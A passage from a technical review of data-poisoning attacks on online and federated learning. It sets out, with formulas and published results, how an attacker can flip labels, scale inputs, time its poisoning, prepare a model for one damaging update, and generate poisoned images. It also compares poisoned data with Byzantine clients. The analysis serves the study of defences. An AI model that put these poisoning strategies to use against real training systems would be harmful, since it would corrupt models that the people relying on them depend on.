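### Labels that depend on the current model

So far the false labels have had nothing to do with the state of the model. Labels of this kind cannot make training diverge. To see why, write the update rule as

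$$\mathbf{w}_{\text{new}} = (\mathbf{I} - \mu\,\mathbf{x}\mathbf{x}^{\mathsf{T}})\,\mathbf{w} + \mu\,\mathbf{x}\,y .$$

The label $y$ appears only in the last term. Stability depends on the matrix that multiplies $\mathbf{w}$, which contains the inputs and the step size. If two copies of the model start from different values and train on the same stream, the gap between them closes at the same rate whether the labels are true or false. Lari and colleagues' limits on the step size therefore still hold, although the model no longer converges to $\mathbf{w}^\star$.

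A malicious client can also look at the model's prediction before it records a label. Suppose it always chooses the label so that the prediction error comes out as $-c$ times the real one. The label now contains $\mathbf{w}$ and changes the matrix. For equal input variances $r$, one round multiplies the average distance from $\mathbf{w}^\star$ by

$$1 - \mu r\left[(1-f) - f c\right].$$

With $f = 0.1$ and $c = 1$, the bracket is 0.8. The model still reaches $\mathbf{w}^\star$ on average, only more slowly, so this attack causes less bias than a blind reversal. If $c$ exceeds 9, the bracket is negative and the distance grows in every round, however small the step. The random scatter grows without bound at a smaller $c$, about 6 for a step size of 0.1 in the running example.

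The false labels in such an attack grow along with the model's error, and an electricity meter that reports the demand of a whole city would attract attention. In classification the labels come from a fixed list, which limits the attacker further. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, proved that in softmax regression, a standard linear classifier, the gradient of a client with poisoned labels can be only a bounded distance from the honest average. (Their paper also compares the mean with robust aggregation rules, which belongs with the defences.)

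Bose and colleagues calculated an upper bound on the long-run average loss in a related case, a linear classifier that trains on one example at a time. The bound holds for any attacker who sees every step of training and corrupts a fixed share of the examples. Each example can change the parameters by only a limited amount, and a penalty on large parameters, with weight $\sigma$, keeps the norm of the parameter vector below $1/\sigma$. On image data with 1% to 5% of the examples poisoned, the loss stayed below the bound under all three attacks tested. The bound also covers changes to the features, and only one of the three attacks changed labels alone.

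### What an attacker gains from choosing labels carefully

Recording a false label may cost the attacker money, effort or a greater risk of discovery. Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023), in *Attacks on Online Learners*, analysed how an attacker would trade this cost against the damage. Their model has one learner and no federation. A "teacher" supplies the true labels, a "student" learns from the stream, and an attacker in between moves each label part of the way towards the label it would like the student to predict:

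$$\tilde{y} = (1-a)\,y + a\,y^{\text{target}} .$$

With $a = 0$ the label stays true, and with $a = 1$ the attacker replaces it entirely. The attacker wants to minimise the sum of two terms. The first is the mean squared difference between the student's predictions and the target's. The second is $C a^2$ times the mean squared difference between the target's predictions and the true labels. The number $C$ sets how heavily the second term penalises tampering, so a low $C$ means a strong attack.

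For a linear student that learns from very large batches, the solution is simple. If the attacker holds $a$ constant, the student ends up a fraction $a$ of the way from the truth to the target. The remaining distance costs $(1-a)^2$ and the tampering costs $Ca^2$, in the same units. The sum is smallest when $1 - a = Ca$, so

$$a = \frac{1}{C+1}.$$

An attack with no penalty ($C = 0$) moves the student all the way to the target, while an attack with $C = 3$ moves it a quarter of the way.

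The effect is more abrupt for a classifier that uses only the sign of the prediction. If the target is the exact opposite of the truth, the student's parameters settle at $(1-2a)$ times the true ones. Predictions are too small in magnitude but keep the right sign until $a$ exceeds one half, when every sign becomes wrong. Accuracy therefore drops straight from 100% to zero as $C$ falls below 1.

The factor $(1-2a)$ has the same form as $(1-2f)$ in the running example, so moving every label a tenth of the way towards its opposite has the same average effect as reversing all the labels of a tenth of the clients. That attack nearly quadruples the regression error, yet a linear classifier with the same bias would make no extra mistakes. An operator who monitors only accuracy could therefore miss an attack until it is close to succeeding.

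### Small batches and short-sighted attackers

In practice the batches of an online learner are small, and this helps the attacker. Margiotta and colleagues studied a "greedy" attacker, who looks only one training step ahead. For batches of $P$ examples with Gaussian inputs, the student's average parameters move this fraction of the way to the target:

$$\left(\frac{P}{P+2}\,C + 1\right)^{-1}.$$

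At $C = 1$ the fraction is 0.5 for very large batches, 0.55 for batches of ten and 0.75 for single examples. The attacker also tampers less as batches shrink, with the average $a$ falling from 0.5 for very large batches to 0.25 for single examples. With single examples, the attacker can concentrate its tampering on those that reveal most about the difference between the current model and the target. In a large batch it has to apply the same $a$ to every label, and the differences between examples average out. An attacker who can set $a$ separately for each example keeps the advantage at any batch size.

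These labels depend on the current model, but they do not make it diverge, because the attacker alters them less as the model approaches the target.

Margiotta and colleagues also considered an attacker who reaches only a share $\rho$ of each batch, and they mention federated learning as a reason for doing so. For large batches, the price of tampering then rises from $C$ to $C/\rho$. For small ones, the fraction is

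$$\left(\frac{P}{\rho P+2}\,C + 1\right)^{-1}.$$

This formula also applies to a simple federation. Under full sharing, five selected clients each take one step from the same model and the server averages the results, which is equivalent to one step on a batch of five. If one of the five is malicious in every round and $C = 1$, the formula gives 0.375, compared with 0.17 for a large batch with the same share of poisoned labels. The equivalence does not hold under partial sharing, where the clients start from different models.

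Looking further ahead would gain the attacker little. Margiotta and colleagues calculated the best attack for a "clairvoyant" attacker, who knows the whole future stream. The greedy attacker usually tampered somewhat more, but a linear student changed in almost the same way under both attacks, even when examples arrived one at a time. The greedy attacker's total cost was only slightly higher than the clairvoyant one's, and lower than that of an attacker who used the same $a$ throughout. Attacks based on reinforcement learning needed longer streams and more computation, and were impractical for large networks. A malicious client that knows the current model and has seen some past data is therefore close to the most dangerous attacker in this setting.

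### Tests on images

To check the theory on real data, Margiotta and colleagues trained classifiers to tell 1s from 7s in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and cats from dogs in the photographs of CIFAR-10. On the digits, they updated all the parameters of a logistic regression and of LeNet, a small neural network. On the photographs, they updated only the last layer of two larger pretrained networks, VGG11 and ResNet18. The student first trained on clean labels until it converged, and then the greedy attack began.

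Accuracy collapsed in every case once the attacker's penalty for tampering fell below a critical value, and the attack was stronger on smaller batches. The results matched the formula less closely for VGG11 and ResNet18, because a penalty on large parameters kept the student away from both the truth and the target. The evidence is also limited because the "true" labels came from a teacher network of the same design as the student, the LeNet results come from single runs, successive examples were independent, and no student had any defence.

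In *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025) tested a setting closer to federated learning, in which several clients compute gradients and the server averages them. The attacker controls the labels of a share $k$ of the examples and may flip a fraction $b$ of those, so it corrupts at most $kb$ of all labels in a round. It can see the current model and all the gradients, which is more than a real client normally sees.

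The attacker ranks its examples by how strongly a false label would push the averaged gradient away from the honest direction, then flips the labels of the top-ranked ones. For softmax regression with plain averaging, provably no other choice of flips obstructs that single step more. The proof does not cover the whole course of training, where a less harmful step now might allow a more harmful one later.

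In tests on all ten classes of MNIST and CIFAR-10, the chosen label flips generally reduced accuracy more than the same number of random ones. The reported damage was substantial with as few as 5% of the labels altered, and training sometimes became unstable. The model made 200 passes over a fixed dataset, so the attack might have a different effect on a stream in which each example appears only once.

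They also separated the effects of $k$ and $b$, using two classes of MNIST. For the same total number of flipped labels, accuracy usually fell further when the attacker could choose them from a larger pool. In a federation, an attacker would therefore do more damage by flipping a few well-chosen labels on each of many clients than by flipping every label on a few clients.

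## Input poisoning and the timing of attacks on a data stream

Corrupting inputs gives an attacker more control over a linear model than corrupting labels, because the input appears twice in the update rule of the running example:

$$\mathbf{w} \leftarrow \mathbf{w} + \mu\,\mathbf{x}\,(y - \mathbf{w}^{\mathsf{T}}\mathbf{x}) .$$

The client uses $\mathbf{x}$ twice, first to make its prediction and then to calculate how far each parameter moves, but it uses the label $y$ only once.

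The client from the honest round has parameters that all equal 0.4 and observes $\mathbf{x} = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0)$ with a true value of 1.4. If an attacker multiplies the label by ten, the prediction error becomes 12.8, and with a step size of 0.1 the first three parameters each rise by 1.28. If the attacker multiplies the input by ten instead, the client predicts 12, the error becomes −10.6, and the same parameters each fall by 10.6. For large false values, the shift grows in proportion to the label but with the square of the input.

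An input attacker also chooses which parameters change. A false input can change a parameter whose true input was zero, which a false label cannot do. Reversing the sign of an input has the same effect on this model as reversing the label, so input poisoning can reproduce the reversed-label attack without changing any labels.

### Scaled inputs can make training unstable

The easiest input attack to calculate multiplies every entry of $\mathbf{x}$ by a factor $c$. A sensor that starts reporting in different units would do the same by accident.

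The step-size limits that Lari and colleagues derived are inversely proportional to the variance of the inputs. Scaling all inputs by $c$ multiplies the variance by $c^2$, so it divides the largest safe step size by $c^2$. In the simulation for which they reported a limit of 0.245, they used a step size of 0.15. The guarantee therefore holds as long as

$$0.15 < \frac{0.245}{c^2}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad c < \sqrt{\frac{0.245}{0.15}} \approx 1.28 .$$

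Inputs 28% too large are enough to lose it. False labels of any size cannot do this unless the attacker adjusts them to the current model.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so training may not diverge even when the guarantee is lost. For Gaussian inputs, the update rule gives the gap between the point where the guarantee is lost and the point where training diverges. The table lists the value of $c$ at each threshold in the running example, with a step size of 0.15. These values are calculations, not published results.

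| Whose inputs are scaled | Guarantee lapses | Server's model unstable, full sharing | Server's model unstable, one parameter exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 clients | 1.28 | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| One client with average inputs | 1.65 | 5.6 | 1.7 |

Full sharing leaves a wide stability margin because the five selected clients all start from the server's model and take one step each, and averaging dampens any step that is too large. If clients exchange one parameter at a time, they train mostly alone, so each client's copy must be almost stable by itself. Otherwise, its growing errors reach the server one parameter at a time.

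Partial sharing reduces the damage from noisy messages, but it should make the network much more sensitive to scaled inputs. An experiment would need many runs to confirm this, because just above a threshold, a few extreme runs dominate the average squared error and most runs could look normal.

### Scaled inputs also bias the model

Suppose the attacker scales a client's inputs but leaves its labels alone. The true relation $y = \mathbf{w}^{\star\mathsf{T}}\mathbf{x} + \nu$ can also be written as

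$$y = \left(\frac{\mathbf{w}^\star}{c}\right)^{\mathsf{T}}(c\,\mathbf{x}) + \nu ,$$

so the parameters that best fit the client's records are $\mathbf{w}^\star/c$. If the sensor also reads too high at prediction time, these parameters give that client perfectly good predictions, and nothing looks wrong locally. The harm falls on the other clients.

Let a fraction $f$ of the clients have scaled inputs, with typical variances. Under full sharing, and as long as training is stable, the average model settles at

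$$\mathbf{w} = \frac{1 - f + fc}{1 - f + fc^2}\;\mathbf{w}^\star .$$

With five malicious clients out of 50 and $c = 3$, the fraction is two thirds. Scaling multiplies a client's influence by $c^2$, so these five clients have as much influence on the model as the other 45 together. Ignoring random scatter, the bias adds 0.078 to the mean squared error, compared with 0.028 when the same five clients reverse their labels. Setting $c = -1$ gives the reversed-label result exactly.

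When $c$ is above 1, however, this bias can only shrink the parameters towards zero. When $c$ is between 0 and 1, the parameters grow, but by less than 3% with five malicious clients. False labels can push the parameters past zero and as far beyond it as the attacker chooses.

### When to strike

An attacker can choose when to poison the inputs in a data stream, but cannot rely on the order of a fixed dataset, because training usually shuffles it.

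In the running example under full sharing, clean data remove 7% of the average displacement per round at a step size of 0.1, and 0.7% at a step size of 0.01. A hundred rounds after an attack stops, less than a thousandth of the displacement remains at the larger step size and about half at the smaller one. An attacker who wants bad forecasts on one cold evening can therefore start late if the step size is large, but has to start hundreds of rounds earlier if it is small.

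*Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) distinguishes two kinds of attacker. A semi-online attacker cares only about the model at the end of the stream, which makes sense if the model is deployed only after training. A fully-online attacker wants to maximise the total error over the stream. Online federated learning fits the second case because clients use the model throughout.

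Both attackers know the whole stream in advance, including its order, and can alter a limited number of examples, as long as the altered features stay between −1 and 1. The victim is a linear classifier that has already been trained on clean data and continues training on one example at a time. The streams contained 400 examples each, drawn from handwritten digits, pictures of footwear, spam emails and synthetic data.

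They tested three ways of choosing which examples to alter. One repeatedly picks the example with the greatest effect on the goal, and another looks for the best unbroken run of examples. The third alters a block at the start and then further examples at regular intervals, to keep the model from recovering. The first two are free to choose any part of the stream, and their choices depended on the step size and the goal:

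| Step size | Semi-online attacker | Fully-online attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | End of the stream | Start, or sometimes spread out |
| Falls with the square root of time | End of the stream | Start, or sometimes spread out |
| Falls in proportion to time | Start of the stream | Start of the stream |

With a constant step size, the effect of early examples fades, so a semi-online attacker waits to poison later ones. A fully-online attacker starts early because the damage then counts for more rounds. The last row differs because the step size in most of those tests fell from 0.25 at the first example to about 0.0006 at the last, so late examples could hardly change the model. This schedule was also the most vulnerable of the three. PSO-Fed uses a constant step size, so the upper right cell describes it best.

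The semi-online goal was easier to achieve than the fully-online one. Wang and Chaudhuri suggest this is because the final classifier depends heavily on a few examples, whereas a fully-online attacker has to keep the error high throughout. For the fully-online goal, the attack that altered a first block and then reinforced it worked best overall.

The input-poisoning attacks also beat label flipping on all the data except the synthetic set. However, the label flipper chose its positions by simple rules (the first examples, the last ones or random ones), while the input attacks optimised their changes and two of the three also optimised the positions. The comparison therefore does not separate the effect of altering inputs from that of good timing, which makes it weaker evidence for the power of input poisoning.

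In federated learning, unlike with a single learner, the effect of a poisoned example can depend on whether the server picked the client in that round. Under full sharing, a client's poisoned examples matter only in the rounds when it is picked. A malicious client that controls its own software can identify these rounds because it receives the server's model, so it could poison only the examples that matter, about one in ten in the running example. An attacker who has only tampered with a sensor cannot identify these rounds and has to poison every example. Partial sharing removes most of the difference between the two attackers, because examples from the other rounds can matter too.

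### Attacking without knowing the future

Real attackers do not know which examples will arrive next. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, treated this as a control problem, like steering a vehicle through unpredictable wind. The attacker observes the current model and the newest example, decides how to alter it, and pays a cost in every round:

$$\text{cost} = \lambda \times (\text{distance of the model from the attacker's goal}) + (\text{size of the alteration}) .$$

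The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the attacker cares about the goal. The attacker tries to minimise the total cost, in which later costs count slightly less than earlier ones.

The attacker uses past examples to simulate how the data stream might continue. It works out the best series of alterations for that simulated stream, makes only the first, and plans again when the next example arrives. Engineers call this model predictive control.

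The clearest test used a learner that tracks the centres of two clusters of numbers. The true centres were −1 and +1, the learner started at −2 and +2, and the attacker wanted to push the estimates outwards to −3 and +3. The total costs over 500 examples were:

| Attacker | Total cost |
|---|---|
| None | 3643 |
| Greedy, minimises the cost of the current round only | 3372 |
| Plans 100 examples ahead | 1265 |
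| Knows the whole stream | 1256 |

The planner's result was within 1% of that of the attacker who knew the future data. The planner made large alterations at the start, accepting high penalties until the estimates were near the target, and then made small alterations to keep them there. The greedy attacker altered every example slightly and never moved the estimates far.

Margiotta and colleagues found the opposite for label poisoning, where a greedy attacker did almost as well as a clairvoyant one. The way a greedy attacker values a single step probably explains much of the difference. The learner in the cluster test had a step size of 0.01, so one altered example hardly moved it, and the immediate benefit was too small to justify the alteration. The shift would have lasted for 100 steps or more, but the greedy attacker did not count the benefit from later steps.

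Tests on ten tasks with real data showed the same pattern. Five used a linear classifier, where the attacker altered only the features, and five used clustering. The planner matched the clairvoyant attacker on all seven tasks where it could look 80 examples ahead, and did worse on the three where it could look only 20 ahead. On all ten tasks, the greedy attack was barely better than no attack.

Zhang and colleagues allowed the planner up to 24 hours on a desktop processor for 300 examples, or almost five minutes per example. That would be fast enough for hourly electricity readings but too slow for a busy website. As an alternative, they trained an attack policy in advance by reinforcement learning. It performed nearly as well as the planner on most tasks and needed no further planning during the attack.

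They also proved that an attacker who estimates the data distribution does nearly as well as one who knows it, if the estimate is accurate enough. In the experiments' settings, the bound is informative only when the estimated probabilities differ from the true ones by at most about 0.01 in total, so the experiments are better evidence than the bound.

All of these attacks targeted a single learner. Planning would be harder for a malicious client in a federation, which would also have to predict when the server will pick it and what the other clients will contribute.

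### Preparing the model for one damaging update

An attacker who makes large alterations at the start may alert an operator who monitors accuracy. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) studies an attack that avoids this. The attacker first steers the model into a state in which it still classifies well but is vulnerable to one particular batch of training data. When the model trains on that batch, its accuracy collapses in a single update, before anyone can stop the training.

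In the main demonstration, a neural network first trained on clean data and reached 83.38% accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs. A preparatory phase of 1,000 updates lowered this only to 82.09%, but one more update, on a clean batch, cut it to 27.66%. Without the preparatory phase, an ordinary poisoned batch cut accuracy from 83.38% to 72.07%.

These figures come from the federated version of the attack, which is model poisoning because the attacker alters the gradients that clients send to the server. Pang and colleagues also tested a version that changes only the training images, by amounts that are hard to see, and it did much less damage. After preparation, a single update lowered accuracy by at most about 12 percentage points, for example from 81.34% to 69.35%. Without preparation, the same kind of poisoned batch lowered it by about 3 points. Preparation made data poisoning about four times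 as effective, but accuracy did not collapse.

The attack probably needs a nonlinear model. In the running example, a model with low error must be close to $\mathbf{w}^\star$ in every direction, because the inputs vary in every direction. An ordinary clean example then produces only a small prediction error and a small update, so the attacker cannot prepare a hidden weakness.

Pang and colleagues calculate the share of poisoned data as

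$$\frac{\text{poisoned share of each batch} \times \text{length of the preparatory phase}}{\text{length of clean training} + \text{length of the preparatory phase}} .$$

In the demonstration, clean training lasted 40 passes over the data and the preparatory phase lasted two, with every item in each batch altered. The share of altered data is therefore $100\% \times 2/42$, or 4.76%. This share depends heavily on how long the system ran before the attack. After 100 clean passes, it would be only 1.96% for the same attack, although the attacker would still control everything the model learned from during the attack. A few clients in a large federation never have that much control. For a system that runs indefinitely, counting more of the past can make the share arbitrarily small, so it is of little use unless reported with the share during the attack.

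### Inputs against labels in network traffic

*Federated Learning Under Attack* (Nowroozi, Haider and colleagues, 2024) compares two kinds of data poisoning. Two clients trained a neural network to separate harmless from malicious network traffic, using two public datasets of about a million records each. The attacker controlled one client's data and either flipped some of the labels (label poisoning) or replaced some values of the most informative feature (input poisoning). The paper concludes that label poisoning fails because it lowers accuracy so much that the attack is obvious, while input poisoning succeeds because accuracy stays high.

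The figures do not support this. On the first dataset, accuracy was 4.3% with 1% of the labels flipped, 96.8% with 3%, 3.2% with 10% and 92.0% with 25%. Flipping more labels should not restore a model's accuracy, and flipping 1% of the labels at one client should not make a binary classifier wrong almost every time.

A more likely explanation is that the network had hardly learned anything. Without an attack, its loss was 0.64 on one dataset and 0.68 on the other, close to the 0.69 of a model that gives both classes a probability of one half. Its accuracy on the first dataset was 96.8% without an attack and 3.2% under the 10% attack, which add up to exactly 100%. A network that gives the same answer for every record would produce this pattern if 96.8% of the records belonged to one class. Any small disturbance could then switch it from one answer to the other.

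The measure of attack success also has problems. For label poisoning, Nowroozi and colleagues calculated it as accuracy on test data with all labels flipped, which equals the share of wrong answers. For input poisoning, it appears to be accuracy on test records with the important feature altered, so a high value would mean the model still answers correctly. The results table for input poisoning leaves out the unsuccessful runs, including one in which accuracy fell to 4.9%. The study therefore doesn't show which attack is more dangerous.

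### Generated inputs

Recent attacks use generative models to produce the poisoned inputs. *PCDM* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a diffusion model, which turns random noise into images step by step. Each malicious client trains one on its own images, with a disturbance built in, and replaces its dataset with the vague images that result, keeping the labels the same. The attack is meant to lower accuracy without making the client's updates look unusual.

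Their comparison of attacks is more informative than the one on network traffic because they tested every attack on the same 100 clients with the same division of the data. The table shows the accuracy after 200 rounds with 30% malicious clients and evenly distributed data. VagueGAN, an older attack, also generates vague images, but it uses a generative adversarial network, in which a generator learns to fool a second network.

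| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7% | 76.3% | 55.7% |
| Heavy noise added to inputs | 98.1% | 73.1% | 48.6% |
| Flipped labels | 98.1% | 72.9% | 46.7% |
| VagueGAN | 97.5% | 71.9% | 39.4% |
| PCDM | 97.1% | 71.7% | 37.3% |

Crude noise in the inputs did as much damage as false labels or slightly less, while generated inputs did more. The difference is large only on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and few examples of each. Sun and colleagues found that an ordinary diffusion model, with no disturbance built in, also lowered accuracy there, which they attribute to each client having little data to train it on. Some of the damage may therefore come from poor image quality rather than from the disturbance.

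VagueGAN did more damage than PCDM in several cases, although PCDM is described as consistently more effective than older attacks. With 20% malicious clients on CIFAR-100, VagueGAN reduced accuracy to 42.4%, compared with 44.7% for PCDM. With 30% malicious clients and unevenly distributed data, VagueGAN reduced it to 35.1% and PCDM to 37.2%. The stronger claim for PCDM is that it is harder for filters and other defences to detect.

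The malicious clients generated their images before training began. Training the generator and producing 3,000 images took about three and a half minutes on a data-centre graphics processor, so an attacker could prepare the images in advance if the stream did not change much. If the stream drifted, the images would become outdated and the attacker would have to retrain the generator.

*PoiCGAN* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) combines input and label poisoning. Its generator produces images of one class already labelled as another, so that the shared model learns to confuse those two classes but still classifies the rest. The attack is aimed at factories that train a shared model to find product defects. The paper reports an average success rate 83.97% higher than older attacks, with a loss of less than 8.87% in accuracy on the main task. An operator would notice a loss near that limit much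 more easily than the 1.3-point loss from the preparatory phase in the demonstration by Pang and colleagues.

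## How much weaker is an attacker who can only corrupt data?

A Byzantine client can send anything that a client with poisoned data would send, so any guarantee against Byzantine clients also covers poisoned data. Whether a data poisoner can do as much harm as a Byzantine client depends on the model, what the attacker can write into a record, and how one measures the harm.

In the running example, the converse holds exactly if the attacker knows the current model and can record any input and label. When all parameters were 0.4, the Byzantine client sent 5 in every entry. A client that follows the protocol sends the same message if it trains on the input (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) with a label of 48. It predicts 2, so the error is 46, and with a step size of 0.1 each parameter rises by 4.6, to 5. The attacker can produce any other message by choosing a different input and label. Under full sharing, the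 server receives identical numbers from the two clients, so no aggregation rule could distinguish them.

However, a label of 48 is implausible when honest labels rarely exceed 3. Suppose the client's software rejects any record whose label has an absolute value above 3 or whose input vector has a norm above 3. Most honest examples pass this check. One false example can then move the client's parameters by at most 1.7, while the message of fives is 10.3 away. The check does not restrict a Byzantine client, which can send that message directly.

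### Turning false gradients into false data

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, proved a general version of the converse for personalised federated learning, where each client keeps its own model and a penalty pulls that model towards the shared one. If a malicious client can bring the shared model to some target by sending false gradients that eventually settle at a fixed value, then there is also a dataset with which it can bring the shared model as close to that target as it likes while following the protocol.

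The proof uses an intermediate attack in which the client reports a false local model. Once the false gradients converge, one fixed local model would have almost the same effect on the shared model as they do. The client can make the system learn that local model by supplying enough examples labelled to match it.

This last step needs a guarantee that a client with enough data ends up with a local model that fits its data, whatever the other clients do. Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that linear and logistic regression have this property if each client's loss is a sum over its examples, so that more data carry more weight. The theorem also requires convex losses, a constant step size and a server that adds up the gradients. It generally doesn't cover deep networks, because different parameters can compute the same function, but it can apply to a final layer trained on top of fixed layers.

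An attacker who can only corrupt data may need many examples or very unusual ones. In linear regression with a squared penalty, a single example is enough, but its input has to grow in proportion to the number of clients and its label with the square of that number. A basic outlier check could catch such an example. If the inputs are of ordinary size, the number of examples needed grows with the square of the number of clients. An attack that needed less data worked on handwritten digits with 2,000 fabricated examples against 60,000 honest ones. The false gradients failed when an unsquared penalty limited each client's influence on the shared model.

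Because of the equivalence, known limits on defences against Byzantine clients also apply to defences against poisoned data. For example, if $f$ of the $n$ clients are malicious, no algorithm can guarantee that the shared model stays closer to the honest average than $f/(n-f)$ times the largest disagreement between honest clients. With five malicious clients out of 50, the factor is one ninth.

The theorem compares only where the shared model ends up. It does not cover the model's errors during training, which matter if clients are already using it then. It also does not cover false gradients that never converge, such as the random noise Lari and colleagues studied.

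### Neural networks

A false gradient for a neural network may not correspond to any possible training example, because a CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers and a network usually has far more parameters. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) tested how much of a gradient attack's damage an attacker can still do by sending poisoned images instead. Whether it sent gradients or images, the attacker knew the current model and could choose new poison at every training step. Earlier comparisons had usually let only the gradient attacker adapt.

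With plain averaging, false gradients reduced accuracy to about 10%, the level of random guessing, even when they made up 1% of each batch. Poisoned images were less reliable. The most effective ones imitated "Little is Enough", a hidden-shift attack like the one Lari and colleagues tested. With 1% poisoned images of this kind and ordinary gradient descent, three of four training runs diverged. Images that imitated two other gradient attacks at most slowed training slightly.

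The choice of training algorithm made a large difference. Adam, a common method that rescales each update, gave no protection against false gradients, but poisoned images could only slow it down. Without an attack, its best accuracy was 67.1%, reached after 4 passes over the data. With 20% poisoned images, it still reached 61% to 63%, but needed 17 to 34 passes. Multi-Krum, an aggregation rule that averages only the gradients closest to one another, accepted about 91% of the "Little is Enough" images when they made up 5% of the batch, and accuracy fell sharply. The attack weakened as Bouaziz and colleagues restricted the images, first to valid pixel values and then to small changes to real pictures.

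El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi also found that their chosen label flips did nearly as much damage as the gradient attack "Little is Enough" on a small neural network when the server used the median or the trimmed mean. But the comparison favoured the flips in two ways. The share of flipped labels matched the share of malicious clients, although the label attacker could pick those labels from a larger pool. The gradient attack also used a fixed strength instead of one tuned to the aggregation rule.

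### The same guarantee for training

Defences may limit both kinds of attacker equally well. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, compared the best guarantees that any training algorithm of the usual gradient-based kind can give. They proved that with poisoned data, the loss can stay above its minimum by an amount of order

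$$\frac{f}{n}\cdot\frac{\zeta^2}{m} ,$$

where $\zeta^2$ limits the average squared distance between an honest client's gradient and the honest average, and $m$ measures how sharply the loss curves. They then showed that a known algorithm, which combines momentum with the trimmed mean, achieves an error of the same order against Byzantine clients. Defending against the stronger attacker therefore costs nothing in the worst case, apart from constant factors.

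A small example shows why poisoned data are enough to cause this error. Suppose 45 of 50 clients hold the value 0, five hold the value $a$, and the server wants the average of the honest values. If the five clients with $a$ are malicious, the right answer is 0. If five of the other 45 are malicious, the right answer is $a/9$. The server receives the same data in both cases, so any answer it gives is wrong by at least $a/18$ in at least one case. The malicious clients only have to hold fixed false data, as in the three-client example of Dong and colleagues.

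The result holds only if clearly fewer than half of the clients are malicious. The number of rounds needed also matches under both threats if the loss curves about equally in all directions.

Farhadkhani and colleagues also compared fully poisoning a few clients with spreading the same share of bad examples over all clients. Concentrating the poison in a few clients does more harm if honest clients' data differ widely. In El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi's tests, label flips did more harm when spread out, but all clients drew data from the same source. An attacker should therefore probably do more harm by spreading the poison when clients have similar data and no defence, and by concentrating it when clients have dissimilar data and filter their own.

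### A gap in performance on new data

In the main result of the 2024 paper, each honest client draws a fresh example in every round, so the loss it bounds is the expected loss on new data. Clients that reuse a fixed dataset can do worse on new examples than on their training examples, and this difference is the generalisation error. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) proved in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* that Byzantine clients can make this error larger than any data poisoner can.

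They measured how strongly the trained model depends on a single honest example. Take two collections of honest data, $S$ and $S'$, that differ in one example, and train on each. The algorithm is $\varepsilon$-uniformly stable if, for every such pair and every test example $z$,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\ell(A(S);z)-\ell(A(S');z)\right]\le\varepsilon ,$$

where $A(S)$ is the model trained on $S$ and $\ell$ is its loss. The expected generalisation error is at most $\varepsilon$, because a model that hardly depends on any single example cannot do much better on the examples it has seen than on others.

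The server in their analysis uses an aggregation rule called SMEA, which averages the $n-f$ gradients that agree best with one another. The losses are convex and smooth, and no example can produce a gradient longer than $C$. After $T$ rounds with step size $\mu$ and $N$ honest examples in total, poisoned data give

$$\varepsilon \le 2\mu C^2T\left(\frac{f}{n-f}+\frac{1}{N}\right).$$

The term $1/N$ would be there without an attack, and the attack adds $f/(n-f)$. A matching lower bound shows that this is the right order. For Byzantine clients that make up at least a third of the total, but less than half, $\varepsilon$ can be at least of the order of

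$$\mu C^2T\left(\sqrt{\frac{f}{n-2f}}+1+\frac{1}{N}\right).$$

With $n=100$ and $f=40$, the attack term is $40/60$, or about 0.67, for poisoned data and $\sqrt{40/20}$, or about 1.41, for Byzantine clients. These expressions omit constant factors, so their ratio of 2.1 is not a prediction. Including the constants from the proofs makes the difference smaller. The table gives $\varepsilon$ in units of $\mu C^2T$, without the $1/N$ term.

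| Threat, 40 of 100 clients | Attack term, constants omitted | Bound with constants |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | 0.67 | at most 1.33 |
| Byzantine clients | 1.41 | at least 1.71 |

In the Byzantine attack behind the lower bound, the model has one parameter. Of the 60 honest clients, 30 always compute the gradient $C$ and 30 compute $-C$, so the honest average is zero. The 40 Byzantine clients all send $2.06\,C$. SMEA selects the 60 messages that agree best, which are the 40 false ones and 20 honest ones at $C$. Their average is $1.71\,C$, so the model moves steadily in one direction.

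If a single honest example changes from $C$ to 0, the Byzantine clients notice the difference in that client's message and switch to sending an enormous value. SMEA rejects it and averages the 60 honest messages, which almost cancel, so the model hardly moves and ends up very different from the one trained before the change.

A data poisoner cannot copy either of the two main steps. It cannot send $2.06\,C$, because no example produces a gradient longer than $C$. It also cannot react to the changed message, because Boudou and colleagues assume that the poisoner fixes its dataset before training starts. At best, it can prepare data that leave SMEA close to a tie, so that changing one honest example makes SMEA swap up to $f$ of the clients it selects.

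Simulations tested the theory with 15 clients, one to seven of them malicious, over five rounds. The generalisation error under the worst data poisoning closely matched the theoretical bound, which rises from 0.026 with one malicious client to 0.31 with seven. The Byzantine attack caused a larger error for every number of malicious clients, even when they made up less than a third of the total. The simulations used the artificial one-parameter problem from the proofs, so they confirm the mathematics but do not show how large the gap between the two attacks would be for a useful model.

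In that problem, the generalisation error is $\varepsilon/(4(n-f))$, so with 60 honest clients it is 1/240 of the values in the table. The ratio between the two threats is the same for generalisation error as for stability, but both errors may be small.

The theory is also weakest with few malicious clients, which is where most systems would operate. When fewer than a third of clients are malicious, the square root appears only in the upper bound for Byzantine clients, and Boudou and colleagues conjecture that the true order is the same as for poisoned data. If the square root were the true order, the difference would be tenfold with one malicious client in 100, because $f/(n-f)$ is about 0.01 and its square root about 0.1. The proven gap is very small for five malicious clients out of 50, as in the running example, where their constants give at most 0.22 for poisoned data and at least 0.25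 for Byzantine clients.

### What carries over to a data stream

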